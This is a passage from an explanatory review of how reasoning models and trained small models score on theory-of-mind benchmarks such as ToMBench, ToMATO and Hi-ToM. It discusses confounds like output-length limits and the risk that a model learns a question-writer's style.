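Reasoning helped on ToMBench and hurt on ToMATO in every pair. The DeepSeek pair is the closest to a test of transfer from mathematics, because DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3. Each of the two Qwen3 models has the same parameters whether reasoning is on or off, so those rows show the effect of reasoning at answer time, not the effect of the training that produced it.

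The output limit also complicates the Hi-ToM results. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English text at about four characters per token. R1's mistakes on Hi-ToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of them may be responses that were cut off before R1 gave an answer rather than errors in its reasoning.

This could also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and making it answer raised its accuracy on Hi-ToM from 48.1% to 70.6%. Similarly, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest, as expected if its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit. The researchers may still be right that long reasoning causes models to make mistakes on complex stories about minds. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

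*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) is more favourable to reasoning models. The researchers used marble-type stories, stories involving sarcasm and double bluffs, and questions about several layers of intention. They also wrote new stories based on small alterations that had made an older GPT model fail, such as making the box transparent so that Sally can see the marble when she returns. They wrote their own versions because newer models might have seen the published ones in training.

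They found that reasoning models coped better with changes to the wording or the task, but they attribute this to the models searching more reliably for the right answer, not to a new way of reasoning about minds. This fits the research they cite on mathematics, where reward training mainly made models better at finding answers the original model could already reach with enough attempts.

Their comparison has weaknesses that they partly acknowledge. Claude was the only model they studied whose reasoning they could switch off completely, so the other comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with other differences between models. They also scored a reasoning model's visible reasoning as its explanation, but asked other models to explain their answers afterwards. This may have made it easier for reasoning models to give good explanations.

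Together, the two papers suggest that general reasoning training helps a model handle unfamiliar versions of a problem, but not on every test. Neither reports the comparison a designer would most want, in which two copies of one model get equal amounts of reward training, one on mathematics and the other on questions about minds, and then take the same new test.

### How leading models score on harder tests

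ToMATO is the best of these three tests for comparing leading models, because its wrong options give few clues and it passed the audit. GPT-4o scored 82.2% on it and o3 scored 81.7%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zhong and colleagues trained scored 90.0%.

The trained model's 90.0% is higher than the crowd workers' 87.3%. This is probably because training on thousands of similar questions taught it what Llama-3-70B, which produced the stored answers, tends to write, and not because it understands people better than people do. GPT-4o and o3 had no such training. The trained model's small gain when it moved from OpenToM to ToMATO is therefore a better guide to its general skill than its 90.0%.

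Some tests from 2026 are harder to pass by matching options or learning an author's habits. Gemini-3-Flash did worse on the household questions in *MindZero* than the three small models trained for them. In *ThoughtTrace*, three leading models guessed users' private thoughts, and on average their guesses scored just below a partial match with the users' notes.

It is hard to say how much a better model could improve on the *ThoughtTrace* scores, because many of the notes depend on things the user never mentioned. Researchers could estimate the limit by giving the same conversations to people who know nothing else about the users and scoring their guesses the same way.
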